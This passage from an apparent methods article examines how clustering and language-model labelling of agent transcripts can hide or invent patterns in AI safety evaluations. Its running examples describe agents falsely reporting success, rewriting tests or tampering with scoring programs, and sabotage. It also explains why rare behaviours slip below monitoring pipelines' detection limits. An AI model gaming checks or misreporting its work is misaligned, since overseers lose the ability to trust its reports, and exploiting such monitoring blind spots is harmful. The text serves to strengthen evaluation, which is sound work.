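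Both groupings are correct, but neither shows that three of the five agents falsely claimed success. Grouping by task misses all three claims. Grouping by cause of failure misses the one in run 4, because the crash is the more obvious explanation and a one-sentence answer has little room for anything else. Changing the number of clusters can't fix this, because the sentences being clustered don't mention the claim. Asking "Did the agent's final report match what it did?" would group runs 3, 4 and 5 together. Unlike "Why did the run fail?", this question also works for runs that passed.

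Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, grouped 214,646 fact-checked claims in two ways. The first grouping sorted the claims into eight topics, and the largest, politics, held nearly 30% of them. For the second, GPT-4o noted how each claim tried to persuade, and two researchers merged the resulting 28,000 codes into 48 strategies. About 65% of the claims appealed to authority, which the grouping by topic could not have shown.

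An evaluator can skip the facet and embed the texts themselves, but the embedding model then determines which texts count as similar, and it may group them mainly by subject matter. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, tested this on 1,024 texts that a language model had written in every combination of four topics, four languages and four styles. K-means on embeddings from the E5 model recovered the topics with an average F1 of 96 out of 100, but scored 27 for both language and style, the same as random assignment. A second embedding model, which received the clustering goal as an instruction, scored 25 on both.

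A facet reduces this problem but may not remove it. "The agent could not repair the calendar program because the command line crashed" mentions the task as well as the cause, so its embedding reflects both. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for diagnosing model failures, therefore builds embeddings meant to capture how a model fails as well as what the input is about. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which deals with failed agent runs, subtracts the average embedding of the corpus so that wording common to all failure reports counts for less. *FailureScope* (2026) relies mainly on which of 18 models fail on each benchmark task and much less on the task's text. It reports that this produces better-separated clusters, but good separation doesn't prove that the failures in a cluster share a cause.

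The wording of the question can also produce false findings. In Transluce's documentation for Docent, a tool for analysing agent transcripts, a worked example in *Analysis Plans* includes a prompt for a short summary of "any mistakes the agent made". Transluce warns elsewhere in the documentation that a model asked to compare two runs is likely to report a difference even where none is valid. A model asked for mistakes could similarly report some in a faultless run, so the prompt should explicitly allow the answer "none".

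### Leaving some transcripts out

K-means assigns every transcript to a cluster, even one that resembles nothing else in the corpus. A common alternative, HDBSCAN, clusters only the transcripts in dense regions and labels the rest −1, for noise. It measures how isolated a transcript is by the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, where the user sets m. It then redefines the distance between two transcripts as the largest of their actual distance and their two isolation values. This moves transcripts in sparse regions away from everything else. HDBSCAN links the transcripts into a tree, starting with the closest, and keeps the groups that reach a minimum size and persist over a wide range of distances.

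BERTopic, a popular program for finding topics, usually reduces embeddings to fewer dimensions and then clusters them with HDBSCAN. It describes each cluster by its most distinctive words. *Multi-scale Hybridized Topic Modeling* (2022) gives a word's score as f_c × log(1 + A / f), where f_c is the word's frequency in the cluster, f its frequency in all clusters together, and A the average number of words per cluster. A word scores high if it is frequent in the cluster and rare elsewhere. For a cluster of agent transcripts, the list might be "test, pass, script", which fits both an agent that repaired the program and one that rewrote the tests.

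*Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) preferred HDBSCAN to k-means for user chats because k-means often forced texts into clusters they didn't fit. But the group of texts that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered as noise can be huge, and analysts are tempted to get rid of it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) clustered the posts and comments on a social network whose members are all AI agents. HDBSCAN classed 49.9% of the posts and 39.7% of the comments as noise, and the researchers then moved all of them to the nearest topic. About half of the posts in the topic counts are therefore ones that HDBSCAN had left unclustered, and readers can't tell this from the final percentages alone.

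HDBSCAN chooses the number of clusters itself, but that number depends heavily on the minimum cluster size, which the user sets. *Top2Vec* (2020) recommends a minimum of 15 documents and warns that larger values are more likely to merge unrelated groups. In *MPTopic* (2023), a minimum of 100 left only seven clusters in about 12,000 messages from 20 newsgroups. A method without a minimum can instead produce many tiny clusters. The organisers of a competition for AI agents used such a method to group short titles of the agents' failures, merging groups until the average distance between them exceeded a threshold. According to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), most clusters held one to three titles, while a few large ones, such as "lack of final answer", covered the dominant failures. The result was sensitive to the threshold and the embedding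 model, and the titles may have omitted context from the full descriptions.

### Letting a language model propose the groups

A language model can also propose the categories directly. In *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads a sample of documents one at a time, along with the current list of topics, and either picks a topic from the list or adds a new one. People write the first few topics. GPT-4 then merges near-duplicates, and a program deletes topics that came up too rarely. Finally, a cheaper model assigns every document to a topic and quotes a supporting passage. Pham and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US Congressional bills, and had to cut long documents to fit the models of the time. LLooM, a related system, lets the user steer the search with a seed term (Islam, 2026, *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters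 with LLMs*).

In Docent's worked example, one model summarises the mistakes in each of 100 agent runs, and a second receives all the summaries in a single call and sorts them into five to ten categories. Asking for so few categories is like choosing a small k, so Transluce suggests clustering again within them until the failures are specific enough to fix. It also notes that the category names can serve as the permitted answers in another pass over the data. This is good practice because it turns the clusters into a codebook, so an evaluator can measure labelling errors as in deductive coding.

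Wang and colleagues let the user state the goal of the clustering in plain English. Their system gives a language model this goal and batches of texts, and prompts it to describe possible clusters, 30 to 50 in all. A second model checks whether each description is true of each text. An optimisation program then selects the requested number of clusters so that each text belongs to about one of them. It adds a penalty of 1 for every text without a cluster and a smaller penalty, typically 0.5, for each additional cluster a text belongs to. On the synthetic texts, the system scored 97 when clustering by language, where k-means had done no better than chance, but only 31 when clustering by style, or 45 with stronger models.

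On 12 realistic problems, the eight clusters selected for each problem covered only 66% of the texts on average. Wang and colleagues count this as a limitation but add that leaving a text uncovered may be better than forcing it into an incoherent cluster. They are surely right about safety tests, because it is useful to know if, say, 34% of runs fit none of the categories, and a method that always reports full coverage can't show this.

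### Names that don't fit and topics that merge

Tamkin and colleagues list cluster names among Clio's weak points. A name may be too broad for a diverse cluster, overemphasise some of its members, or be wrong about others. When they checked the names of potentially harmful clusters by hand, the most common fault was too general a description of the type of harm. In a safety report, a cluster named "Agent manipulated the test environment" might contain agents that rewrote the scoring script and others that only installed a missing package. The name would be loosely accurate, but readers would take the cluster's percentage for a rate of cheating.

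Merging clusters can erase a category. When Wang and colleagues clustered encyclopaedia entries, their system combined "Animal" and "Plant" into "Biology". This mistake is benign in an encyclopaedia, as they noted, but merging refusals with failed attempts in a capability test would not be benign.

Islam uses a language model to repair clusters after HDBSCAN has formed them. GPT-4o summarises the five texts nearest the centre of each cluster and judges whether the summary fits them. The system discards clusters that fail, merges similar ones, and has GPT-4o assign every text to one of the final labels. On 20,000 X posts about veganism, the system reduced 359 clusters to 232 and then grouped these under 14 labels. The check can catch a cluster whose core is incoherent, but it misses texts at the edge that don't fit, because GPT-4o sees only the five most typical texts. The implementation merges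 clusters whenever the similarity of their summaries' embeddings passes a threshold, although the paper presents merging as going beyond embedding similarity. Summaries such as "the tests passed" and "the agent said the tests passed" could well be similar enough to merge.

*ProbeAgent* applies a stricter rule, in which a language model checks the description of a group against every failure in it and the nearest failures outside it. If the description doesn't fit all the members, or fits any of those neighbours, the group remains unresolved. A new failure may match several descriptions or none. The rule guards against overbroad names but leaves fewer groups named, and it still relies on the checking model's judgement.

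### Why rare behaviours disappear

Suppose that agents tampered with the scoring program in 10 of 10,000 runs, and that k-means has put those 10 in a cluster with 500 ordinary failures. Giving the 10 tampered runs their own centre would lower J by about 9.8d², where d is the distance between the centres of the two groups. Splitting the ordinary failures into two equal halves would lower J by 125e², where e is the distance between the centres of the halves. With one more centre to place, splitting the ordinary failures lowers J more whenever e exceeds 28% of d, because there are so many more of them.

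The cluster's name is also unlikely to reveal the 10 runs. A random sample of 50 from that cluster contains about one of them on average, and roughly 35% of samples contain none. Even when one appears, the name is unlikely to reflect it, because Clio's prompt specifies a name that fits most of the answers, not just one or two.

Other methods remove small groups by rule. With a minimum size of 15, HDBSCAN can't make a cluster of 10 runs and will probably label them as noise, unless it absorbs them into a larger group. To protect privacy, the ordinary version of Clio drops clusters that involve too few accounts or conversations, though Anthropic switches this off for safety investigations. Wang and colleagues select a fixed number of clusters, and choosing one that covers 10 otherwise uncovered texts reduces the penalty by only 10. If larger clusters already cover those texts, adding the small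 one increases the penalty. Pham and colleagues object that such a rule may discard topics that differ in meaning but often occur together. For example, a cluster of false claims of success could be discarded if those claims mostly follow tool crashes.

Pham and colleagues' own method has a similar weakness. GPT-4 proposed topics from a sample of 1,000 bills, and the program deleted any topic that came up fewer than 10 times. One of these was "Culture", the subject of 23 of the 32,661 bills in the corpus. A random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one such bill on average. To reach the threshold reliably, a topic has to make up more than 1% of the corpus. They recommend trying several thresholds, but a lower one can't recover a topic or behaviour that is missing from the sample.

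Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio did expose a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam, because their conversations formed a large and conspicuous cluster even though no single one broke the rules.

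One remedy is to screen the corpus before clustering. Clio can have a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation and keep only the matches, as Anthropic did for conversations about the 2024 US elections. In the invented corpus of 10,000 runs by models A and B, the reading model would flag 376 runs for false claims of success, 180 of them correctly. Screening would raise the share of true cases from 2% to 48%, enough for them to form their own clusters. But the screening question has to define the behaviour, so screening doesn't help with rare behaviours that nobody has foreseen.

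Repeated runs may help with those. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), the combined results of several runs covered all eight failure types that experts had defined, and did better than any single run. The experiment can't show how many types the experts had missed. An evaluator can also read the noise group by hand, since unusual transcripts tend to end up there, although on the AI agents' social network that would have meant reading half of all posts.

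## Testing whether clusters are real patterns

K-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for, whether or not the corpus contains any groups. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, agents give up at moments spread evenly between the first message and the last one allowed. With k set to 2, the algorithm splits the runs near the middle, and J, the total squared distance to the cluster centres, is 75% lower than with a single cluster. A reading model that sees examples from each half might name them "early resignation" and "persistence until exhaustion". Both names would fit, and running k-means again would put the border in almost the same place, even though the agents don't fall into two types.

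Real corpora may be closer to a continuum than their cluster names suggest. Tamkin and colleagues regard even the chats that Clio sorts as a continuum. A cluster with an arbitrary border may still be useful. For example, the share of agents that give up in the first half of their budget is a good statistic, as long as readers know that the halfway cutoff is a choice.

Cluster names also add false confidence, because they often state a cause. In an example prompt, Transluce asks a model to cluster failed attempts to open files "by root cause", so each category will be named after a cause that nobody has tested. Transluce's *Docent Agent* suggests splitting clusters until each is specific enough to act on. This is sensible for debugging, but a narrow category can be just as arbitrary as a broad one, and every split leaves fewer transcripts to support each category.

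### Clio's validation

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage of Clio by hand and tested the system on synthetic conversations with known topics. The summaries were 96% accurate overall, with 93% accuracy for random conversations and 98% for conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. They also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. The titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters from random conversations and 96% of those from flagged conversations. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock that might appear in a cluster about business case studies.

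These are good results, at least for chats, but they show only how well the members of a cluster fit its name. The reviewers looked for conversations that didn't belong in a cluster but didn't check whether any were missing from it, so the 3% measures precision, not sensitivity. Another grouping might also fit its names equally well. Both groupings of the five invented failures in the previous section would have passed this review without error, although neither reveals the false claims of success.

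For the synthetic test, Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories, such as "financial planning and investment". Claude then invented narrower topics within each category and wrote 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without knowing the categories, then received the list and assigned each cluster to the best-fitting category. This put 94% of the chats in the right category, while random guessing would have put 5% there. On 19,488 chats in 18 categories of harmful or unethical requests, accuracy was 84%. The team attributes the drop mainly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the synthetic chats worse, and partly to overlap between the categories.

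The 94% measures how well Clio sorted chats into categories it was given. To see whether Clio could discover the categories itself, the team also ran it without the list, but they judged the result only qualitatively. Most of the top-level categories looked sensible. But Clio put a significant fraction of the chats about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", so anyone counting geopolitics chats by the top-level names would have missed them.

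Synthetic chats are also easier to sort than real ones. Claude wrote each chat to illustrate a single category, so there were few of the mixed and borderline cases that are common in real chats. Each category had about 970 chats on average, so the test provides little evidence about categories of ten or twenty. Long agent runs differ even more from the test chats, because in a single run the agent may refuse, try again, lose access to a tool and then misreport the outcome.

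### Running the clustering again

There is no agreed method for testing whether clusters are real patterns. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 56 studies that used language models to find themes in text and found that evaluation methods varied widely. A surgeon they interviewed, who had analysed patient interviews by hand, compared evaluating such themes to "shooting in the dark". Yi, Nguyen and colleagues' proposals include repeating parts of the pipeline with new random seeds or on bootstrap samples (random draws from the corpus, with replacement) and measuring agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index.

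Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 7 in the next. The index gets round this by looking at pairs of transcripts. Let N be the number of pairs in the corpus, A the number that the first run puts in the same cluster, B the number that the second run puts in the same cluster, and S the number that both runs do. Then

ARI = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

AB/N is the value of S expected by chance, given the cluster sizes. The index is 1 for identical groupings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and negative for groupings that agree less than expected by chance.

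Suppose one run groups six transcripts as {1,2,3},{4,5,6} and another groups them as {1,2},{3,4,5,6}. Only transcript 3 has moved. There are 15 pairs. The first run puts 3 + 3 = 6 of them together and the second 1 + 6 = 7. Four pairs are together in both: 1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6. Chance would give 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, so

ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

The raw agreement is much higher. Four pairs are together in both runs and six are apart in both, so the runs agree on 10 of 15 pairs, or 0.67. With many clusters, raw agreement becomes almost meaningless. If two runs each scattered a large corpus at random over 50 equal clusters, they would agree on about 96% of pairs, because nearly all pairs would be apart in both. The adjusted index would be close to 0.

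Even the adjusted index can stay high when the most important cluster is lost. Suppose there are 20 clusters of 500 ordinary transcripts each, and one cluster of 10 transcripts in which the agent tampered with the scoring program. If a second clustering differs only in merging the small cluster into a large one, the index is still 0.999, because the 10 transcripts account for very few pairs. Evaluators should therefore test every cluster they intend to report. For each repeat of the clustering, they can find the new cluster that overlaps most with the original and divide the number of transcripts in both by the number in at least one, a ratio called the Jaccard index. For the tampering cluster, this would be 10/510, or 0.02.

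No passing threshold is generally accepted, so the evaluator has to set one before seeing the results, for instance a Jaccard index of at least 0.75 in nine reruns out of ten. Rerunning k-means with new seeds is a weak test because it changes only the starting centres. Rerunning on subsamples is stricter, and for agent tests the subsamples should leave out whole tasks. In UK AISI's study, each model attempted every task ten times, so a random 80% of the transcripts would still have included practically every task. A cluster caused by one peculiar task would therefore have survived every rerun.

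### Repeatable clusters that are wrong

In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a grouping that keeps recurring is likely to be correct. They used Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), an older method that treats a topic as a set of word probabilities and a document as a mixture of topics. LDA also describes how to generate documents, so they could produce corpora whose true topics they knew. They generated 50 corpora of 1,000 documents each from the same ten topics, ran LDA 50 times on each corpus, and compared the results with each other and with the true topics. They repeated this for five sets of topics, ranging from sets whose topics shared no words to sets whose topics overlapped heavily.

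The topics from repeated LDA runs generally resembled each other more than they resembled the true topics. The exception was the set of topics with no words in common, where the ten most probable words LDA found for each topic matched the true ones about as well as they matched across runs, or slightly better. Even for these topics, the full word probabilities were much closer to each other across runs than to the true probabilities.

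The experiment used random strings of words and a method that current pipelines rarely use for grouping transcripts, so it can't show how often stable clusters of agent runs are wrong. The reason for the result probably applies to agent runs too, though. A new seed changes only the random part of a method, so any systematic distortion stays the same. Every rerun of a Clio-like pipeline on the same summaries uses the same facet question and the same embedding model. If the summaries leave out false claims of success, the clusters will leave them out on every rerun, even with an adjusted Rand index near 1.

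Stability was more useful for choosing the number of topics. In most of the simulations, repeatability rose noticeably as the number of topics approached the true number, ten, or levelled off there, though the signal was weak when topics overlapped heavily. Choosing the number by coherence, a common measure of how strongly a topic's top words go together, tended to give too few topics whenever the topics overlapped. Magsarjav and colleagues explain that merging related topics can produce a broad, coherent topic but erase the distinctions between the originals.

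Magsarjav and colleagues tested real messages from 20 newsgroups. The top words were most repeatable at about 20 topics, which matches the number of newsgroups, but the full word probabilities were most repeatable at 13, the smallest number they tried. An evaluator who chooses k by stability should therefore say which measure of stability was used, and preferably try more than one.

### Comparing clusters with human themes

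Reruns share the pipeline's systematic errors, so an independent standard has to come from outside the pipeline. One option is for people to read a sample of the transcripts and derive their own themes without seeing the clusters. Yi and colleagues suggest scoring the similarity of every human theme to every machine theme, then finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Pairing the two most similar themes first can miss that matching, as in this invented example.

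| | "False claim of success" (human) | "Skipped tests" (human) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cluster 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Machine cluster 2 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The shortcut pairs cluster 1 with "false claim of success" and leaves cluster 2 with a theme it hardly resembles, for a total of 0.90. The best matching swaps these pairings, for a total of 1.45. With a threshold of 0.6, the clusters cover both human themes under the best matching but only one under the shortcut. The same procedure can match the themes of two machine runs. Magsarjav and colleagues used a shortcut of this kind to align their topics, after finding in preliminary experiments that it made little difference.

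Yi and colleagues recommend reporting coverage (the share of human themes with a match above the threshold) and novelty (the share of machine themes without one). They also point out that human and machine themes often overlap only partly, so a single machine theme may correspond to several human ones. One-to-one matching doesn't remove that problem, but its strictness is an advantage for safety tests because a cluster that mixes refusals with failed attempts can count as a match for only one of the two.

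Matching themes by the similarity of their names is as unreliable as merging clusters that way. It is safer to compare the transcripts that support each theme, an option Yi and colleagues also mention. An evaluator might require a machine match for every human theme that the readers consider serious. There is no obvious pass mark for novelty, because a machine theme without a human counterpart may be an invention or something the readers overlooked, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out which.

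### Intruders and reassignment

The intruder test checks whether a cluster's members have something visible in common. A judge, either a person or a language model, sees several members of one cluster mixed with a single text from another and has to pick the intruder. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) applied the test to clusters of sentences from book reviews in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*. GPT-4.1 saw four members and one intruder each time, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Its accuracy depended on how the researchers chose the sentences.

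| | Intruder from a random cluster | Intruder from the nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Four members near the centre | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Four random members | 77.4% | 72.4% |

Majer and colleagues conclude that the clusters are coherent and separable. All four accuracy figures are far above chance, but taking members from near the centre raised accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points, while the choice of intruder made little difference. Typical members therefore make a cluster look much more coherent than it is. A report that illustrates each cluster with its most typical transcripts misleads readers in the same way. The pass mark should apply to the hardest version of the test, which uses random members and an intruder from the nearest cluster.

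Some of the errors came from GPT-4.1 and others from the clustering. One cluster contained sentences about lists of books that everyone should read. Most recommended the book, but one reviewer couldn't see why it was on such lists. GPT-4.1 picked that sentence as the intruder and missed the real one. The clustering had grouped sentences by subject, regardless of opinion. A cluster of agent runs could similarly combine runs where the agent repaired a test file with runs where it tampered with one. A person should read a sample of the errors, because the score alone doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 or the clustering caused them.

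For agent transcripts, the intruder should also come from the same task as the cluster's members. Otherwise, if a cluster called "false claims of success" consists mostly of programming tasks, a judge can spot an intruder about a spreadsheet without noticing whether anyone made a false claim.

Reassignment tests whether a cluster's name and description fit its members and exclude other transcripts. The evaluator removes the cluster labels and asks a reader to place each transcript under one of the listed names and descriptions, or under "none of these". The reader should work from the transcripts, because summaries may omit the relevant behaviour, and should preferably be a person or a model that didn't write the names. If the reader doesn't place a member back in its cluster, the name fails to describe it. If the reader places transcripts from other clusters there, the behaviour also occurs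 outside the cluster, which the review of Clio's assignments could not detect. A cluster passes if the reader places most of its members and few other transcripts in it, with both thresholds set in advance.

Smetana and Khazanovich (2026), in *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling*, made reassignment part of the clustering. They used k-means to group 1,519 engineering articles from one journal by their abstracts, and had GPT-4o-mini name the groups. The pipeline then classified the abstracts again, measured how well the classifications agreed, and reworked the unstable clusters. A manual check of a random sample still found an accuracy of only 75.9%, so people need to check the clusters even when consistent reassignment has filtered out some bad ones.

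### Corpora without structure and corpora with planted behaviour

None of these tests would reliably expose the false types in the opening example. The halves are stable, their names fit, and a reader who knew the names could put nearly every run back in the correct half. The halfway split fails only when compared with a corpus known to have no groups. Magsarjav and colleagues ask what a topic model finds when a corpus has no strong topics, but all their simulated corpora had ten topics.

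To build such a corpus from embeddings, an evaluator can shuffle each coordinate separately among the transcripts. This keeps each coordinate's range of values but removes the combinations that could form groups. The evaluator then clusters, say, 100 shuffled corpora with the same k and records how far J falls in each. The real corpus passes if its J falls further than in at least 95 of the shuffled ones. The agents in the opening example have only one coordinate, the moment of giving up, so the evaluator compares them with newly generated, evenly spread moments instead. J falls by about 75% in those too, so the two types of agent fail the test.

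Passing shows only that the corpus has some structure. In an agent test, the similarity between runs of the same task would practically guarantee a pass. An evaluator who claims to have found patterns of behaviour should therefore shuffle only among runs of the same task. This keeps the differences between tasks in the comparison corpus, so the real corpus passes only if it has structure beyond those differences.

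The naming step needs its own test. The evaluator draws random groups of summaries from the whole corpus and has the naming model name them with the usual prompt, adding that it may answer "no common theme". If the model regularly gives random groups specific and confident names, its names for the clusters are weak evidence that the summaries in each cluster have anything in common.

The opposite test plants a behaviour that the pipeline ought to find:

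1. Collect transcripts in which people have confirmed the behaviour, from many different tasks and in varied wording.
2. Add them to the corpus at several rates, such as 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 5%.
3. Run the whole pipeline, including the extraction of facets, with the settings used for the real analysis.
4. Check whether one cluster contains most of the planted runs, whether they make up most of that cluster, and whether someone who doesn't know about the planting can recognise the behaviour from the cluster's name.
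5. Repeat each rate with different transcripts.

The pipeline's detection limit for a behaviour is the lowest rate at which it reliably passes all three checks. Ten successes out of ten would be a reasonable standard for reliability, although the true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If the limit is 2%, sabotage could occur in nearly 2% of runs without being detected, so the lack of a sabotage cluster doesn't show that the rate is below, say, 0.5%.

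The limit will be too optimistic if the planted cases are too easy, as many of METR's prompted examples were. Runs from a single prompt may also form a cluster because of their shared wording rather than what the agent did. The test can only use behaviours that somebody has thought of, so it provides little evidence of how the pipeline would handle unexpected ones.

### Testing the cause in a cluster's name

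A cluster can pass every test described so far and still be named after the wrong cause. To test the cause, researchers can change it and run the agent again. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on InterCode, a set of fairly easy capture-the-flag puzzles. GPT-4o initially solved 68.6% of its attempts, with five runs at each of 79 tasks. Docent then clustered the reasons the agent got stuck, using a large language model to propose the clusters and a smaller one to assign reasons to them. Many runs had failed because an external tool was missing. A second round of clustering showed which tools the agent had tried to use. After the team installed them, the solve rate rose to 78%.

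The increase of 9.4 percentage points is too large to be luck, since the difference would have a standard error of at most about 3 points if the runs were independent. The increase is also better evidence than the clusters themselves. Meng and colleagues warn that Docent's summaries "often contain false positives", but the agent did better after the changes regardless of any errors in the summaries.

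It is less clear which change helped. Meng and colleagues credit the installation of 14 missing packages, but they also gave the agent internet access. At least one task required a download, and the agent could solve it reliably once it was online. The agent might also have looked up answers online, as GPT-5 did in CAISI's tests, and Meng and colleagues found a published solution to one of the tasks. Running the benchmark with only the packages and then with only internet access would have separated the two explanations. It would also help to know whether the improvement was mainly in the tasks that the cluster had linked to missing tools. If other tasks improved just as much, the cluster's explanation would be in doubt.

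After the changes, GPT-4o still failed every attempt at 11 tasks. The team examined these by hand and found that four were broken. For example, one had a wrong answer key, and two required the agent to look at an image, which the set-up didn't allow. The agent solved five of the other seven after some help. A cluster called "task too difficult" would have been misleading for most of the 11, but the help varied a lot. Success after a reminder to look at a file named "hidden" suggests that the agent had overlooked something. Telling it where on a disk to search gives away part of the solution, so success after that is weaker evidence of why it had failed.

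Smaller changes to a test show more clearly what caused a behaviour. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents assist with harmful requests, Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after an error message had shown it a file path containing "benchmark/harmful_tools". Meng and colleagues shortened the path to "tools", and Claude no longer refused. The original path seems to have triggered the refusal, but without this experiment a reading model would probably have filed the run under refusals of plagiarism. In a port of the Cybench security tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved a task by reading a flag left in an exposed file. When the team removed the flag, the agent failed all ten attempts.

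Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of experiment. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, mostly simple things such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit, typically across 30 responses. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, differences of less than about 25 percentage points can be hard to tell from chance. In one case, the explanation was that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error, which predicts that renaming the parameters should remove the error. Karvonen and colleagues call the explanations "often compelling" but don't treat them as ground truth, because many probably leave out important details or are partly wrong. Cluster names call for even more caution,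 because they usually haven't been tested by experiment.

An evaluator can test a cluster called "gave up after a tool crash" in a similar way. Docent saves snapshots of the agent's machine during a run, so the evaluator can restart the agent from the moment before the crash. The evaluator should do this many times with a working tool and equally often with the crash left in. The second set of runs is essential because an agent that gave up once may well carry on at the next attempt, even if the tool crashes again.

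## How results change with the prompt, the model and the run

Results can vary between runs because an agent may behave differently on the same task and a reading model may label the same transcript differently. The label may also change if the evaluator rewords the prompt or switches to another reading model. These changes can affect which tested model appears worse. In the invented corpus, A and B each falsely claim success in 2% of their 5,000 runs, but the reading model flags 237 of A's runs (4.7%) and 139 of B's (2.8%). The gap is more than five times its standard error, so A would appear worse in a significance test. The test accounts for chance variation in which runs the evaluator collected, but not for the choice of reading model and prompt.

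### Running the same configuration again

A provider's hardware and numerical precision can change a language model's output even at temperature 0, the most repeatable setting, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that models used as judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which compares pairs of answers, found that an average of 11 runs were needed for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs.

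The effect on a count is usually smaller than these figures suggest. Suppose 300 of A's transcripts are borderline and the reading model flags each one half the time. The total then varies with a standard deviation of about nine transcripts, or 0.17 percentage points, but the list of flagged transcripts changes a lot. Repeating the run therefore matters more for an evaluator who publishes individual cases than for one who publishes a rate. High percentage agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a stable list, because high agreement is easy to reach when the behaviour is rare.

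Noise between runs matters more when samples are small and the gaps between scores are small. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals were about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that 38% to 100% of the variation between runs came from the researchers' choice of temperature. Each judge's severity, its tendency to mark high or low, hardly changed with temperature, so repeating the marking "sharpens a biased estimate". Rerunning the reading model on the invented corpus would likewise give about 4.7% and 2.8% every time.

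### Changing the wording or the settings

To isolate the effect of wording, an evaluator has to account for ordinary variation between runs. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares each judge's agreement across different wordings with its agreement across repeated runs of the same wording, using 25 judges and 880 items. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest drop was 0.181, on a task with ordered ratings, and the next largest was 0.057.

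Some rewordings of a prompt change the question being asked. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a model chose which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Its answers shifted by 85 percentage points depending on whether the prompt told it to judge as the founder or as an environmental activist. This test used a single pair of plans and a drastic change of role, so it doesn't establish how far labels usually move. But smaller changes could matter too. In a safety test, people could easily treat "you are a security auditor" and "you are reviewing a colleague's work" as interchangeable openings, though the model might apply a different threshold for cheating under each.

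Settings that look purely technical, such as batch size, can matter as much. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked models whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by humans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of them as AI-written when it read them one at a time, under eight configurations. When it received ten reviews per prompt, it labelled between 11 and 13 of the 100 as AI-written. An evaluator who batched short transcripts to save money could similarly report a rate of 13% for a behaviour that appears in none of them.

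### Changing the reading model

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, repeated the labelling for two published studies with eight language models and left the rest of each analysis unchanged. One study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils. The programme's effect on pupils' social studies essays was 0.44 when humans marked them and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when the language models did. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores, gpt-oss-120B, gave a fairly modest effect, while Gemma-3-27B's scores correlated less well but gave the effect closest to the human estimate.

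The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. Human coders had found that it does. Two of the eight models, including Gemma-3-27B, gave the opposite result. The human coders were crowdworkers, whose labels may contain errors too, but the models can't all be right when they contradict each other. Yang and Wang ran every model at temperature 0, so repeating any one of them would not have shown that the result depends on the model.

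Their simulation shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to such comparisons. The true effect of a drug on the log-odds of a side effect was 1.0. A labeller that made random errors in 15% of cases estimated the effect at 0.62. Another was right in 93.6% of cases but mostly missed side effects among treated patients, and its estimate was 0.37. A third was right in 93.8% of cases but mostly missed them among untreated patients, and its estimate was 1.43. The invented corpus has the same problem, with model A and model B in place of treated and untreated patients, except that the reading model's errors there are false alarms.

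A provider can also change the reading model without telling the evaluator. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns of such silent updates but doesn't measure their effect. Differences between announced versions suggest how large it could be. In Thomas and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 Chat labelled 8% of the human-written reviews as AI-written under a leading prompt, and GPT-5.2 Chat, released a month later, labelled none. If an evaluator had A's transcripts read before such an update and B's after it, the effect of the update would look like a difference between A and B. Reading both models' transcripts in random order over the same period prevents this. Rereading a fixed set of a few hundred transcripts at the start and end can reveal an update, provided the evaluator knows how much the labels normally vary between runs. Running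 a downloaded model avoids silent updates.

### The LLM hacking study

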